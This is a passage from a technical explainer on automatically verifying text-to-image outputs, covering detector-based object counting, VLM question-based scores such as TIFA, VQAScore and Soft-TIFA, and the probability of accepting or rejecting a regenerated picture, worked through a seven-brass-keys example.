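Next, the program drops boxes below a threshold *T* that depends on the requested number *n*. The threshold is .7 for up to three objects and .3 for ten or more. In between, it is

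*T*(*n*) = .7 − .4 × (*n* − 3) / 7

It then adds up the remaining confidences and averages the sums over the three detectors *d*:

soft count = ⅓ Σ_d Σⱼ ρ_dj, for boxes *j* with ρ_dj ≥ *T*(*n*)

Finally, it puts the soft count into NumBench's relative-error formula, so the score is 1 minus the error divided by the requested count, with a minimum of 0.

Suppose a picture has seven correct keys, and all three detectors find each of them with an adjusted confidence of .9. The soft count is 7 × .9 = 6.3, so the score is 1 − .7/7 = .90. The table shows the results for other numbers of keys at the same confidence.

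| Keys in the picture | Soft count | Score for a request of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.4 | .77 |
| 7 | 6.3 | .90 |
| 8 | 7.2 | .97 |
| 9 | 8.1 | .84 |

The picture with eight keys scores higher than the correct one with seven, so no passing threshold would include the correct picture and exclude the other. The metric can still be used to rank systems over thousands of pictures if the confidence errors are similar for each system, but not to check whether a single picture is right.

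Another reason not to use the metric as a counter is that its threshold changes with the number requested, from .47 for seven objects to .41 for eight. In the same picture, a box with a confidence of .45 would therefore count if the prompt asked for eight keys but not if it asked for seven. Wadhwa and colleagues say that the metric is an evaluation score and not an independent estimate of the count.

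They also computed a simpler score that counts every box above .5 as one object. A picture of seven correctly detected keys then scores 1. For requests of 1 to 25 objects of one kind, the simpler score was .043 higher on average across the open and specialised methods, and the general ranking stayed the same.

The choice of detector mattered more. When Wadhwa and colleagues replaced the three detectors with any single one, the overall score shifted by at least .10, more than the .069 difference between CountGen and Bounded Attention for 1 to 25 objects. Scores from studies that use different detectors are therefore hard to compare.

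### Newer detectors and counters

SAM 3, which produced many of the automatic counts above, takes short phrases such as "yellow school bus" as input. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes training data with four million different phrases, including misleading ones that name something similar to what the picture shows. Human and automatic checkers confirmed that the labels covered every matching object, which is important for counting.

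On LVIS, a collection of photographs with many kinds of object, SAM 3 reached an average precision of 48.8, compared with 38.5 for the best earlier system. This score combines missed objects, false detections and the accuracy of the outlines, so it isn't the percentage of pictures in which SAM 3 counts correctly.

SAM 3 separates the question of whether an object is present from the question of where it is. For each candidate object, the final score is

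final score = presence score of the phrase × object's own score

This helps prevent false detections when the named object is absent, but it can also remove every correct detection at once. If seven keys each score .95 and the presence score for "key" is .5, the final scores are all .475, so a threshold of .5 gives a count of zero instead of seven. An empty result may therefore mean that the phrase didn't fit the picture.

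A user can give SAM 3 an example by drawing a box around one key it missed, and the model will look for similar objects. A box around a wrong detection marks what to exclude. According to Carion and colleagues, examples are especially useful when the model misses some objects or when the category is rare. They also note that some phrases have no single correct reading, such as "mouse", or "mirror" when it is unclear whether the frame is included. For their tests, they collected labels from three experts and allowed more than one valid interpretation.

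CountGD was designed for counting. It extends Grounding DINO and accepts a phrase, example boxes or both. *CountGD* (2024) reports that methods using example boxes did significantly better than those using text alone. For the keys, someone could mark one key and let the program find the rest, but a person would have to do this for each new picture.

Zhao and colleagues found that CountGD counted exactly right in 99.78% of their simple drawings of 1 to 50 rabbits on a grey background. But they had chosen rabbits because CountGD recognised them most reliably. Two counting methods they compared did substantially worse on natural pictures than on synthetic ones. For their tests on realistic scenes with two to six objects, they also checked the counts by hand.

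### Errors in crowds

Even a small chance of missing each object makes an exact count unreliable. If a detector has a 95% chance of finding each key, independently of the others, it finds all seven in about 70% of correct pictures (0.95⁷), and the other 30% are wrongly rejected. It would also miss exactly one key in about 28% of pictures with eight, making them appear to have seven. With twenty objects, the chance of finding them all falls to 36%. These figures are only illustrative, because real misses tend to occur together, for example when one kind of object is difficult to detect.

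In *Same Layout, Different Count*, Yue and Vance tested three detectors on clean grids. They pasted copies of an object into each grid, so they knew the correct count. The table gives the percentage of grids that each detector counted exactly. The first three columns are for objects chosen because SAM 3 could detect them. The last column is for objects that weren't chosen this way, and gives the range across requested counts of 12 to 30.

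| Detector | 12 objects | 20 objects | 30 objects | Unselected objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 90 | 83 | 83 | 76–79 |
| Grounding DINO | 85 | 75 | 40 | 45–78 |
| OWLv2 | 69 | 60 | 40 | 36–59 |

SAM 3 was the most accurate. Most of its errors on the unselected objects were counts of zero, and these errors came mainly from a few kinds of object. A detector that works well for cups may therefore fail almost every time for keys, so it needs to be tested on the kind of object being counted.

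Generated crowds are harder than clean grids. The next table gives the median counts for FLUX.2 [klein] on the same sixteen kinds of object.

| Requested number | 12 | 16 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, people | 12 | 15 | 19 | 20 | 9 |
| Median, SAM 3 | 7 | 7 | 8.5 | 10 | 3.5 |

SAM 3 found roughly half as many objects as people did, although its counts rose and fell with theirs. Grounding DINO found fewer objects when the prompt asked for twenty-five than when it asked for twelve, while people found more. A study that relied only on Grounding DINO would have wrongly concluded that the model draws fewer objects when asked for more.

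SAM 3 also miscounts small numbers of objects. When FLUX.2 [klein] was asked for two, four, six or eight objects, people found the requested number in 59% of its pictures, compared with 39% for SAM 3 on the same kinds of object, so part of the low accuracy SAM 3 measured was its own error. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at a lower resolution, people and SAM 3 both gave 33%, so the size of the error depends on the generator and the objects.

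SAM 3 found no objects in 24% of the pictures from Qwen-Image, the most accurate generator in this study, most often when the request was for four to twelve objects. But people found exactly the requested number in 94% of Qwen-Image's pictures for both four and six objects. A program that rejected every picture with a SAM 3 count of zero would therefore discard many correct pictures.

A very low detector count can be misleading too. Yue and Vance had people recount 32 pictures that started from a planted grid and in which SAM 3 had found less than half the requested number of objects. People agreed that the number was below half in only 15 of them.

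### What the scores conceal past ten objects

A single picture should be checked for the exact count, because someone who asks for seven keys wants seven. To compare generators, researchers also use more lenient measures. Zhao and colleagues report the average error in the number of objects and the share of pictures whose count is within two of the number requested, so a picture with five to nine keys would pass.

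A model can improve greatly on one of these measures and still do poorly on another. After fine-tuning, FLUX.1-dev's average error for requests of 1 to 50 animals fell from 13.8 objects to between 4.1 and 4.5, depending on the amount of training data. But its exact-match rate stayed below 23%, so most of the counts were still wrong.

Relative error has a more serious weakness. Yue and Vance considered a generator that ignores the number and always draws sixteen objects. Its errors at five typical requests are easy to work out:

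| Requested number | 12 | 16 | 20 | 25 | 30 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error | .33 | 0 | .20 | .36 | .47 | .27 |

For comparison, two simulated generators followed the requested number loosely. The looser one had a mean relative error of .38, and the tighter one .25. The constant guess of sixteen therefore beats a generator that does draw more objects when asked for more, because sixteen is never very far from any of the requested numbers.

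The exact-match rate doesn't solve the problem. The constant guess is exactly right for one of the five requests, so it scores 20%, while the loose followers score 5–7%. Qwen-Image scored 21% on these requests. If the test had left out the request for sixteen, the constant guess would have scored zero, so the choice of requests can largely decide the result.

Plotting the number drawn against the number requested makes the difference obvious. A model that always draws the same number gives a flat line, while one that loosely follows the request gives a rising line. To measure order, Yue and Vance recommend testing a few dozen kinds of object at four or five widely spaced requested numbers, and counting with people or with a detector that has been checked against human counts.

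### When the count should be undecided

A checking program doesn't have to return "pass" or "fail" for every picture. "Undecided" is the better answer when the evidence fits both, and several signs of this are easy to detect:

- The count changes from right to wrong when the threshold or overlap limit changes slightly.
- Two detectors give different counts, and at least one of them gives the requested number.
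- The detector finds nothing, but the picture seems to contain objects.
- Two boxes overlap so much that they could be one object or two.
- An object is cut off by the frame, or two objects share a part.

For the seven keys, a cautious program could run two detectors, each with two overlap limits and three thresholds. It would pass the picture if nearly all the counts were seven, and fail it if all were well below or well above seven. Otherwise, it would return "undecided", save the boxes and send the picture to a person. The invented picture with the crossing keys would be undecided because its counts range from five to nine, and a person looking at the boxes could quickly find all seven keys.

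The exact limits should come from labelled pictures of keys made by the same generator in the same style. If the detector often misses keys in linocuts, for example, every setting could give a count of four for a picture with seven. Agreement between settings shows only that the count is stable. Agreement between detectors is somewhat better evidence, but they may have been trained on similar photographs and miss the same small objects.

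Leaving out undecided pictures can also distort a comparison between generators. Yue and Vance tested a rule that accepts a count only if at least two of three detectors agree. When Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was asked for twenty objects, SAM 3's median count over all pictures was six, but the median among pictures with an agreed count was one. The detectors probably agreed more easily on pictures with few objects, so the crowded ones dropped out. A comparison that uses such a rule should therefore report the share of undecided pictures for each requested number.

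## Checking a picture by asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) can check nearly every atom in a prompt by answering questions about the picture. This includes attributes such as "folded", which object detectors don't detect, and relations such as keys lying on a table, which the positions of boxes test only crudely. Scores built from a VLM's answers match people's judgments much better than earlier similarity scores do. VLMs still often answer hard counting questions wrong, but accuracy improves a great deal when the VLM only marks the objects and an ordinary program counts them.

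### One score for the whole picture

CLIPScore, the oldest of these methods, is the cosine between CLIP's vectors for the picture and the prompt, and involves no questions. Because it is a single number, a low score doesn't show whether the map is missing or the table is brown. CLIP also counts poorly and has trouble with combinations of objects and attributes, as Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *TIFA*. A picture with six keys could therefore score as high as one with seven.

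Some researchers had a captioning model describe the picture and then compared the caption with the prompt. This fails whenever the caption leaves out the detail being checked. For example, if the prompt includes keys and a map on a table, the caption "keys on a table" fits the picture whether or not the map is there.

### Questions written from the prompt

TIFA replaces the single comparison with a list of questions. It works in five steps:

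1. The language model GPT-3 splits the prompt into elements. For "A photo of three dogs", these are "photo", "three" and "dogs".
2. It assigns each element to one of 12 categories, such as counting, colour or material.
3. It writes two questions per element. For "three", they are "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?", with the choices 1, 2, 3 and 4.
4. A second language model answers the questions from the prompt alone. The program drops any question on which the two models disagree.
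5. A visual question-answering model answers the remaining questions from the picture.

If *a*ᵢ is the expected answer to question *i* and *â*ᵢ is the model's answer, the score is the share of matches:

TIFA = (1/*N*) Σᵢ 1[*â*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ]

People reviewed 1,000 of the questions that passed the filter and found only seven unreasonable. Spearman correlation compares two rankings, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. TIFA's scores had a correlation of 0.60 with human judgments, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore. But only 986 of the benchmark's 25,829 questions concern counting, so the overall correlation is weak evidence of how well TIFA checks numbers.

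The list of choices can also hide a wrong count. Most of the answering models first produce a free-form answer, and the program then picks the choice most similar to it. If the picture shows six dogs but the choices are 1 to 4, the program could pick the expected answer, 3.

Another weakness is that a language model may fail to write questions for every part of a complex prompt, as Kamath and colleagues note. If a prompt asks for a folded map but no question mentions the folds, drawing the map unfolded doesn't lower the score.

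### Questions that wait for other questions

A language model can also ask about the same thing several times. Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026), in *DynEval*, found that VLMs tend to write overlapping questions, which inflates the score. They follow the *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, a method from 2023, in requiring questions that each test one fact and have valid dependencies. For the keys, such a list could look like this:

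| No. | Atom | Question | Ask only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keys | Is there a key? | |
| 2 | seven | How many keys are there? | 1 is "yes" |
| 3 | brass | What metal do the keys look like? | 1 is "yes" |
| 4 | map | Is there a map? | |
| 5 | folded | Is the map folded? | 4 is "yes" |
| 6 | table | Is there a table? | |
| 7 | green | What colour is the table? | 6 is "yes" |
| 8 | on | Are the keys and the map on the table? | 1, 4 and 6 are "yes" |

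The linocut style needs separate questions about visible marks, such as flat ink and hard edges.

Suppose the picture shows seven brass keys on a green table but no map. The question "Is the map folded?" then has no correct answer, because it assumes there is a map. A VLM that has to answer "yes" or "no" may well answer "yes". It may also answer "yes" to question 8, since the keys are on the table. The picture would then score seven out of eight, or .88, even though it lacks one of the two things the user wanted on the table.

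The graph prevents this by counting a question as failed if any question it depends on has failed:

*b*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ × (the product of *b*ⱼ over all questions *j* that *i* depends on)

Here *a*ᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the score is the average of the *b*ᵢ. Questions 4, 5 and 8 now fail, and the score falls to 5/8, or .63. Four extra questions about the keys, all answered correctly, would raise it to 9/12, or .75, with no change to the picture, so each question should test a different fact.

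A drawback of dependencies is that one mistake by the VLM can fail several questions. If it overlooks a small map in a correct picture, "folded" and "on" fail too. The strict score is 0 with or without dependencies, because the failed map question is enough to fail the picture. Dependencies therefore matter mainly for the average score and for finding out what went wrong.

### One question about the whole prompt

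VQAScore goes back to a single number but gets it from a VLM. The program inserts the whole prompt into one question and asks for a one-word answer. For the example, the question would be "Does this image show seven brass keys and a folded map on a green table, as a linocut print?" The score is the probability that the VLM assigns to "Yes":

VQAScore = *P*("Yes" | picture, question)

A VLM calculates a probability for every possible next word, so the program can read the probability of "Yes" even if "No" is more likely. The method doesn't need a language model to write questions, and it can't omit part of the prompt. But it doesn't show which part of the prompt the picture got wrong, and a VLM may assign a high probability to "Yes" because the picture matches most of the prompt.

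*FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt describing a person hitting a hard drum with sand on it. A correct picture should show the sand flying up, and only Stable Diffusion 3.5, out of five generators, drew this. Its picture received a VQAScore of .909, while two wrong pictures received .967 and .954. CLIPScore also gave the correct picture the lowest score.

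### Averaging the probabilities

Soft-TIFA, which Kamath and colleagues developed for GenEval 2, combines the separate questions of TIFA with the probabilities of VQAScore. The benchmark builds its prompts from templates, so a program can also build the questions from templates, one for each atom. The VLM then gives a probability *p*ᵢ for the expected answer to each question. There are two versions of the score:

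arithmetic mean = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *N*

geometric mean = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*N*)

The arithmetic mean estimates the share of atoms that are right. The geometric mean should follow the strict score more closely, because one very low probability lowers it much more than it lowers the arithmetic mean. The table shows this with invented values for the eight content atoms of the example. Only the probability for "seven" changes, and the others stay at .95.

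| Probability for "seven" | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| .95 | .95 | .95 | .66 |
| .5 | .89 | .88 | .35 |
| .05 | .84 | .66 | .03 |
| .001 | .83 | .40 | .0007 |

When the VLM assigns a probability of only .05 to the count being right, the arithmetic mean is still .84. The geometric mean drops to .66, which is still far from zero.

One bad answer also lowers the score more when the prompt is short. If one atom has a probability of .05 and the rest have .95, the geometric mean is .36 for three atoms and .71 for ten. A single passing score for all prompts would therefore be stricter with short ones. For checking one picture, the lowest probability is a safer measure, and it also shows which atom to inspect.

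The geometric mean doesn't estimate the share of correct pictures either. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image averaged 44.6 on this score, but people judged only 31.0% of its pictures fully correct. Qwen-Image averaged 33.8, against 26.8% judged fully correct, so the score also exaggerated Gemini's lead. The arithmetic mean was much closer to the share of atoms that people judged correct, at 82.8 against 84.4% for Gemini.

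### The test against human labels

To compare the methods, Kamath and colleagues measured how well each one separates the pictures that people had marked as fully correct from the rest. They used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct picture scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

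AUROC = Pr(correct > wrong) + ½ Pr(correct = wrong)

Suppose two correct pictures score .9 and .7, and three wrong ones score .8, .4 and .2. There are six ways to pair a correct picture with a wrong one, and the correct picture scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 83%. Random scores would give 50% on average.

The table gives the results in per cent, all with Qwen3-VL as the VLM. "Rewritten" means the generator received an expanded prompt, but the questions always came from the original prompt.

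| Method | All prompts | Original only | Rewritten only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-TIFA, geometric mean | 94.5 | 94.2 | 94.4 |
| Soft-TIFA, arithmetic mean | 93.0 | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| VQAScore | 92.4 | 93.5 | 90.5 |
| TIFA | 91.6 | 91.2 | 91.2 |

The geometric mean scored highest in every column. It put 94.5% of pairs in the right order and about 5.5% in the wrong order, compared with 7.6% in the wrong order for VQAScore and 8.4% for TIFA. VQAScore with GPT-4o, a closed model, put only 91.2% in the right order.

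AUROC measures how often a correct picture scores above a wrong one, so 94.5% is not the share of pictures the method judges correctly. In the small example above, no passing score separates both correct pictures from all the wrong ones. Many of the benchmark's pairs are also easy, because the wrong picture may come from an old generator that missed most of a long prompt. A score based only on prompt length would beat 50%, since short prompts succeed far more often. For the keys, the relevant test would compare correct pictures with near misses for the same prompt.

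Kamath and colleagues also tested whether the methods go out of date. They used three VLMs released between August 2024 and September 2025 to score pictures from older and newer generators. VQAScore separated the pictures less well when the generator was newer than the VLM. Soft-TIFA's performance declined less, perhaps because a question about one atom is easier to answer for an unfamiliar kind of picture. They caution that a longer gap between the VLM and the generator could cause the same decline in Soft-TIFA.

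Marjit and colleagues tested the methods on other sets of pictures with human ratings. These are the Spearman correlations:

| Set of pictures | CLIPScore | VQAScore | Soft-TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench | .17 | .55 | .48 |
| TIFA | .30 | .70 | .68 |
| RichHF | .06 | .48 | .63 |
| GenEval | .07 | .51 | .60 |
| EvalMi | .26 | .61 | .72 |
| T2I-Eval-Bench | .07 | .33 | .42 |

Soft-TIFA beat VQAScore on four of the six sets and did worse on two. Prompts outside GenEval 2 don't follow its templates, so a language model has to write the questions and can again miss something. This may account for some of Soft-TIFA's weaker results. CLIPScore was far behind on every set.

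Marjit and colleagues have a competing method, DynEval, so they aren't neutral. Their larger model had a higher correlation than Soft-TIFA on four of these six sets. But half of DynEval's score is for image quality, so an attractive picture with six keys could gain points unrelated to the prompt.

### Judges on 27 kinds of failure

An overall score can hide large differences between kinds of error. Hayes and colleagues therefore defined 27 failure modes, such as wrong counts, colours on the wrong object, garbled text and impossible physics. They wrote 25 to 30 prompts for each and made pictures with FLUX and four versions of Stable Diffusion. A person then labelled whether each picture showed the failure being tested.

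The automatic check has three stages. The language model Llama 3 turns the prompt into a question, using a template for the failure mode being checked. A vision-language model (VLM) answers the question from the picture. Llama 3 then compares the answer with the prompt and returns a verdict with an explanation. For a prompt that specifies three dogs, the VLM only has to count the dogs in the picture.

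On average, these verdicts agreed with the human labels in 67.4% of cases, compared with 57.7% for VQAScore with a passing score of .9. The researchers also tested three VLMs separately and found little difference between them, with average accuracy of 76.5% for Molmo-72B, 75.5% for InternVL3-78B and 74.2% for Pixtral-124B.

Results varied widely between failure modes:

| Failure mode | What the VLM has to do | Agreement with people |
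|---|---|---|
| Wrong counts | count each kind of object | "near-human" for FineGRAIN |
| Long text | read out the text | "near-human" for FineGRAIN; below 30% for VQAScore |
| Colour on the wrong object | name each object's colour | 84% for VQAScore, its best result |
| Surreal scenes | describe the surreal elements | below 50% for FineGRAIN |

The good result for counting shows that the check can reject wrong counts, but not that it would accept a correct picture, such as one with exactly seven keys. According to the human labels, all five generators failed on every counting prompt, so a judge that rejected every picture without looking would have agreed with people every time. The same limit applies to long text, because no generator succeeded there either.

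The overall average needs similar caution, because people accepted only about 33% of the pictures, averaged over the five generators. A checker that rejected every picture would therefore agree with people about 67% of the time, about as often as FineGRAIN. Hayes and colleagues say they limited the comparison to prompts on which at least one generator succeeded and at least one failed, which would lower this baseline. But they also report results for counting, where no generator succeeded, so it isn't clear which pictures the average includes.

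Stanford AIMS Lab's *FineGRAIN (T2I)* is a larger set of human labels for about 760 prompts and 17 generators, including newer ones such as Qwen-Image and Nano Banana 2. If some of these generators drew the right number of objects, researchers could use the labels to measure how often a judge wrongly rejects a correct count.

### Why judges miscount

A VLM can answer how many keys are in a picture without considering each key exactly once. It turns the picture into a set of vectors and produces the answer word by word, so "seven" can come from a general impression of the heap, like a person's estimate at a glance. Zhao and colleagues show that OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash miscount crowded scenes and partly hidden objects, but their examples don't give an error rate.

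Small objects make the task harder. A VLM represents the whole picture with a limited number of vectors, so a tiny key may hardly affect any of them. In GenOlympiad, tiny objects are one reason the system sometimes can't grade a picture. Objects that overlap or nearly match the background in colour also make the task harder. Brass keys would be harder to check on a yellow table than on a green one.

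Hayes and colleagues found that, for some failure modes, vision-language models did worse as judges when they saw the original prompt, because they became more likely to confirm that the picture matched it. VQAScore is susceptible to this effect because it always includes the whole prompt in its question. Hayes and colleagues also found that judges often overlooked distorted bodies and sometimes explained the distortions they noticed as optical illusions.

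A likely cause is the training data, in which captions usually describe what the picture shows, so a VLM learns that text and picture tend to agree. "Are there seven keys?" also contains a plausible answer, unlike "How many keys are there?"

GenOlympiad's instructions for writing grading programs are meant to avoid such hints. The step that looks for objects must not receive the expected number. Questions must not contain words such as "correct", or any examples, because the VLM may treat an example as a list of things to find. The phrase naming the object must be short, since long phrases can make the VLM refuse to answer. These rules presumably come from experience, but the GenOlympiad paper doesn't report how much each one helps.

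Researchers could easily measure how much an expected number in the question changes a VLM's answers. They could show the VLM pictures of six keys, include "six" in some copies of the question, "seven" in others and no number in the rest, and then compare the answers.

### Boxes first, then a program that counts

In GenOlympiad's grading, the VLM (Gemini 2.5 Flash by default) reports what is at particular places in the picture, and a program does all the counting and other arithmetic. The language model Claude Opus 5 wrote a grading program for each of the 801 prompts, using a fixed set of 43 operations such as cropping.

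Grading begins with easy questions, such as whether the picture contains many dice and whether their top faces are visible. If any answer is "no", the picture scores zero. This saves work, but a single wrong "no" gives a correct picture a score of zero. The instructions therefore advise against adding a general question about the scene by default, because it tends to reject the pictures that most correctly show an unusual request.

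Hard questions follow, and 557 of the 801 tasks need visual evidence for them. Applied to the keys, the procedure would be:

1. Ask the VLM for a box around every key, without mentioning seven.
2. Have a program draw the boxes on the picture.
3. Show the VLM each box and ask whether it contains a key.
4. If the boxes aren't right, try again until they are or the limit on attempts is reached.
5. Have the program count the confirmed boxes and compare the total with seven.

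The count is the number of confirmed objects, not the number of boxes first proposed. For a prompt that asks for 23 dice with a total of 131, the VLM also reads the number on each die. The program saves each die's position, size and value, then counts the dice and adds up their values.

Other requirements need lines instead of boxes. One prompt asks for a compass needle that points towards the setting sun. The system draws a line along the needle and an outline around the sun, then asks the VLM whether the line lies on the needle. A program calculates whether the line meets the outline. The VLM therefore only has to judge whether the line and the needle coincide, which is easier than judging direction.

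Checking boxes one by one removes false ones but misses any key without a box. To check for exactly seven keys, the program should therefore also ask the model whether any key lies outside the boxes. It also has to remove duplicates, because two boxes around the same key would both pass.

GenOlympiad exempts counts of up to ten from this loop, so it might grade the seven keys with a direct question. It reports no separate test of direct answers for such small numbers. Other automatic counts often go wrong below ten, so it makes sense to use the loop for the keys anyway, at least if they overlap.

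### How well the grading agrees with people

Hu and colleagues recruited 41 people to answer 365 questions about pictures from five generators. Three people answered each question without seeing the VLM's answer, and the researchers used the majority answer. They then ran the human answers through the same scoring program.

The most important comparison covers 117 hard questions that need visual evidence. The VLM agreed with people on 80 of them (68.4%) when it answered directly and on 107 (91.5%) with boxes or lines, an improvement far too large to be chance. Not all 117 questions concern counting, so 91.5% isn't an accuracy rate for counts.

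Asking the same question several times would probably not have helped as much. On the easy questions, taking the majority of three answers raised agreement only from 94.7% to 95.3%. A direct test would give the VLM as many attempts at a hard question as the loop uses.

For all 365 questions, the verdicts were:

| | Automatic pass | Automatic fail |
|---|---|---|
| People pass | 174 | 13 |
| People fail | 4 | 174 |

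The system wrongly accepted 4 of 178 failures (2.2%) and wrongly rejected 13 of 187 passes (7.0%). It was therefore stricter than people, whereas Hayes and colleagues observed a tendency to agree. Neutral questions and the need to confirm each object may both have made it stricter.

Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with GPT-5.6 or GPT-4.1 changed few answers, and each pair of VLMs agreed on at least 96.7% of the questions. This makes it less likely that the results depend on one company's model, although all three could still miss the same small object.

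The study tests only the answers to the questions, not the choice of questions. If a grading program contains no question about the folds in the map, people and the VLM can agree on every answer even though the picture fails to match the prompt. To test the whole method, people would have to judge pictures against the full prompt without seeing the questions.

### The cost, and pictures without a verdict

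This grading takes an average of 59.5 VLM reads per image. VQAScore needs one, and Soft-TIFA would need eight for the content atoms of the example. Grading one generator on all 801 tasks takes about 48,000 reads. Checking a single picture of keys would take far fewer reads than a benchmark task with dozens of objects, because most of the reads are used to confirm each object.

If the system can't place reliable boxes or lines within its limit of attempts, it withholds the result instead of scoring zero, so a correct picture isn't penalized for having partly hidden objects. For a single picture, a withheld result means "undecided", and a person can look at the boxes and finish the count.

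However, withheld pictures, like undecided detector counts, can distort a comparison of generators because the published averages leave them out. Suppose a generator has a strict score of 20% on the pictures that receive a verdict. If 10% of its pictures receive no verdict, its score on all its pictures could be anywhere from 18% (if those are all wrong) to 28% (if they are all right). If 30% receive no verdict, the range is 14% to 44%.

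Weaker generators also tended to have a larger share of pictures without a verdict. Across 25 systems, the Spearman correlation between that share and the strict score was −0.92. Many of those pictures probably contain merged or badly formed objects and would have failed. If so, leaving them out makes weak generators look better than they are and narrows the gap to the strong ones.

Hu and colleagues kept a task in the benchmark only if at least two of five trial generators received a score on it, which removed prompts that the system could rarely grade. Users' own prompts haven't been filtered this way, so the share of pictures without a verdict could be higher for them than in the benchmark.

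## Using checks to accept, reject or regenerate a picture

Detectors, questions and style comparisons each check only part of a prompt, so a user has to combine their results into one decision. The safest rule is to accept a picture only if every atom passes its check. Some accepted pictures will still be wrong, and their share depends on the generator as well as the checks. If the generator rarely gets a prompt right, most of the pictures that pass can be wrong, even when the check seems accurate.

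### A procedure for the keys

1. Save the user's prompt word for word and list its atoms before a language model rewrites it. A person should read the list, because no check will cover an atom that isn't on it.
2. Choose a check for each atom, and fix the wording of the questions and the thresholds in advance.
3. Run the checks on the finished picture.
4. Reject the picture if any atom clearly fails, and accept it if they all pass.
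5. If no atom fails but some are undecided, show a person the picture with its boxes and let them decide.
6. Save the picture with the original prompt, the atoms, the model versions, the settings, the result for each atom and the number of attempts.

| Atom | Check |
|---|---|
| seven | a VLM marks and confirms each key, and a program counts the boxes |
| keys, map, table | a detector or a VLM finds each one |
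| brass, folded, green | a VLM answers a question about a close-up of the object |
| on | a VLM answers a question about the picture with all three objects outlined |
| linocut print | the CSD margin, plus questions about flat ink, hard edges and blur |

The count is the atom most likely to fail, so checking it first saves work.

The record has to include the wording of the questions because a small change can reverse a verdict. Li and colleagues' study of counting checks includes a generated picture of a dresser on which people counted six drawers, as requested. One VLM also counted six when it could only answer with a number, but rejected the picture when it was allowed to call the picture unsuitable.

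Requiring every atom to pass also increases false rejects. If each of nine checks independently passes a correct atom 98% of the time, only 83% of correct pictures are accepted (0.98⁹). The wrong pictures that are accepted mostly have a single fault. If each check passes a broken atom 10% of the time, a picture whose only fault is having six keys has about an 8.5% chance of acceptance, but a picture with three faults is accepted only if three checks each make an error.

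### How far to trust an accepted picture

Suppose the whole procedure passes 90% of correct pictures and 10% of wrong ones. If *h* is the share of the generator's pictures that are correct, then

share of accepted pictures that are correct = 0.9*h* / (0.9*h* + 0.1(1 − *h*))

The table works this out for 1,000 pictures.

| | 60% correct | 4% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct pictures accepted | 540 of 600 | 36 of 40 |
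| Wrong pictures accepted | 40 of 400 | 96 of 960 |
| Accepted pictures that are correct | 93% | 27% |

Both rates are realistic. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 58% of its pictures fully right on GenEval 2's three-atom prompts and 4% on the ten-atom prompts. A check that is good enough for a short prompt can therefore be nearly useless for a long one.

For difficult prompts, the false-accept rate matters most, and it is hard to measure precisely. If a user tests the check on 100 wrong pictures and it rejects them all, the true rate could still be about 3%. If the generator is right 4% of the time, a 3% false-accept rate would mean that 44% of the accepted pictures are wrong.

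### Trying again until a picture passes

If each attempt has a 4% chance of producing a correct picture, twenty attempts will produce at least one 56% of the time (1 − 0.96²⁰), but the user still has to find it among about nineteen wrong ones. The table shows what happens if the user accepts the first picture that passes the check and gives up if none passes in twenty attempts. In every row, the check passes 90% of correct pictures.

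| Wrong pictures that pass | User gets a correct picture | User gets a wrong picture | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 68% | 6% |
| 1% | 48% | 13% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 52% | 1% | 47% |

If the check accepts 10% of wrong pictures, it will usually accept a wrong one before a correct one appears. Allowing more attempts wouldn't help, because each accepted picture would still have only a 27% chance of being correct.

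The same check is more useful if a person makes all twenty pictures and looks at every one that passes. On average, fewer than three pass, and there is a 52% chance that at least one of them is correct. Even a check that is too weak to use alone can therefore save most of the work of looking through the pictures.

These calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, but some prompts are much harder than others. For *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) made 32 pictures with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for each of GenEval's 100 prompts about relative position. According to the benchmark's detector, 16% of the pictures were correct. If every prompt had that success rate, 99.6% of the prompts would have had at least one correct picture, but only 69% did. When a prompt has failed many times, changing its wording or the method is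 likely to work better than trying another seed.

### When a second check helps

Requiring a picture to pass two checks lowers the false-accept rate only if the checks make different mistakes. Suppose each passes 10% of wrong pictures. If their errors are independent, both pass 1%. If they always err on the same pictures, both pass 10%, and the second check adds nothing. In between, with a false-accept rate *f* for each check and a correlation ρ between their errors,

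wrong pictures that pass both = *f*² + ρ*f*(1 − *f*)

A modest correlation of 0.3 between the two checks' errors raises the share of wrong pictures that pass both from 1% to 3.7%. To measure this correlation for a real pair of checks, a user can collect wrong pictures that one check passed and count how many the other also passes.

A second check also rejects more correct pictures. If each check passes 90% of correct pictures and their errors are independent, only 81% pass both. The second check is usually still worth using for a difficult prompt. When 4% of generated pictures are correct, it raises the share of accepted pictures that are correct from 27% to 77%.

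Different VLMs can make similar mistakes. Li and colleagues tested VLMs from the Qwen and Gemma families on pictures from Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2-dev. Every combination of model and instructions underestimated the gap people saw between the two generators, by 7.5 to 25 percentage points. When the researchers added a third generator, Z-Image, all four combinations they tested ranked it and FLUX.2-dev in the opposite order from people, so a vote among those four would have given the same wrong ranking.

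A stronger model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. GPT-5.5 matched people's count in only 59.92% of the countable pictures of clover leaves. Pairing a detector with a VLM, or a count with a measurement of positions, is more promising than asking two similar VLMs the same question. Any such pair still needs testing on pictures that contain errors.

### A judge from the generator's own family

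Some systems use the generator to check its own pictures. *MODUS* (2026) describes a model that makes several pictures, tries to locate the requested objects in each, and keeps the picture where it locates them most confidently. This needs no other model, but if the generator has learned an object's appearance incorrectly, the picture and the check could both be wrong in the same way.

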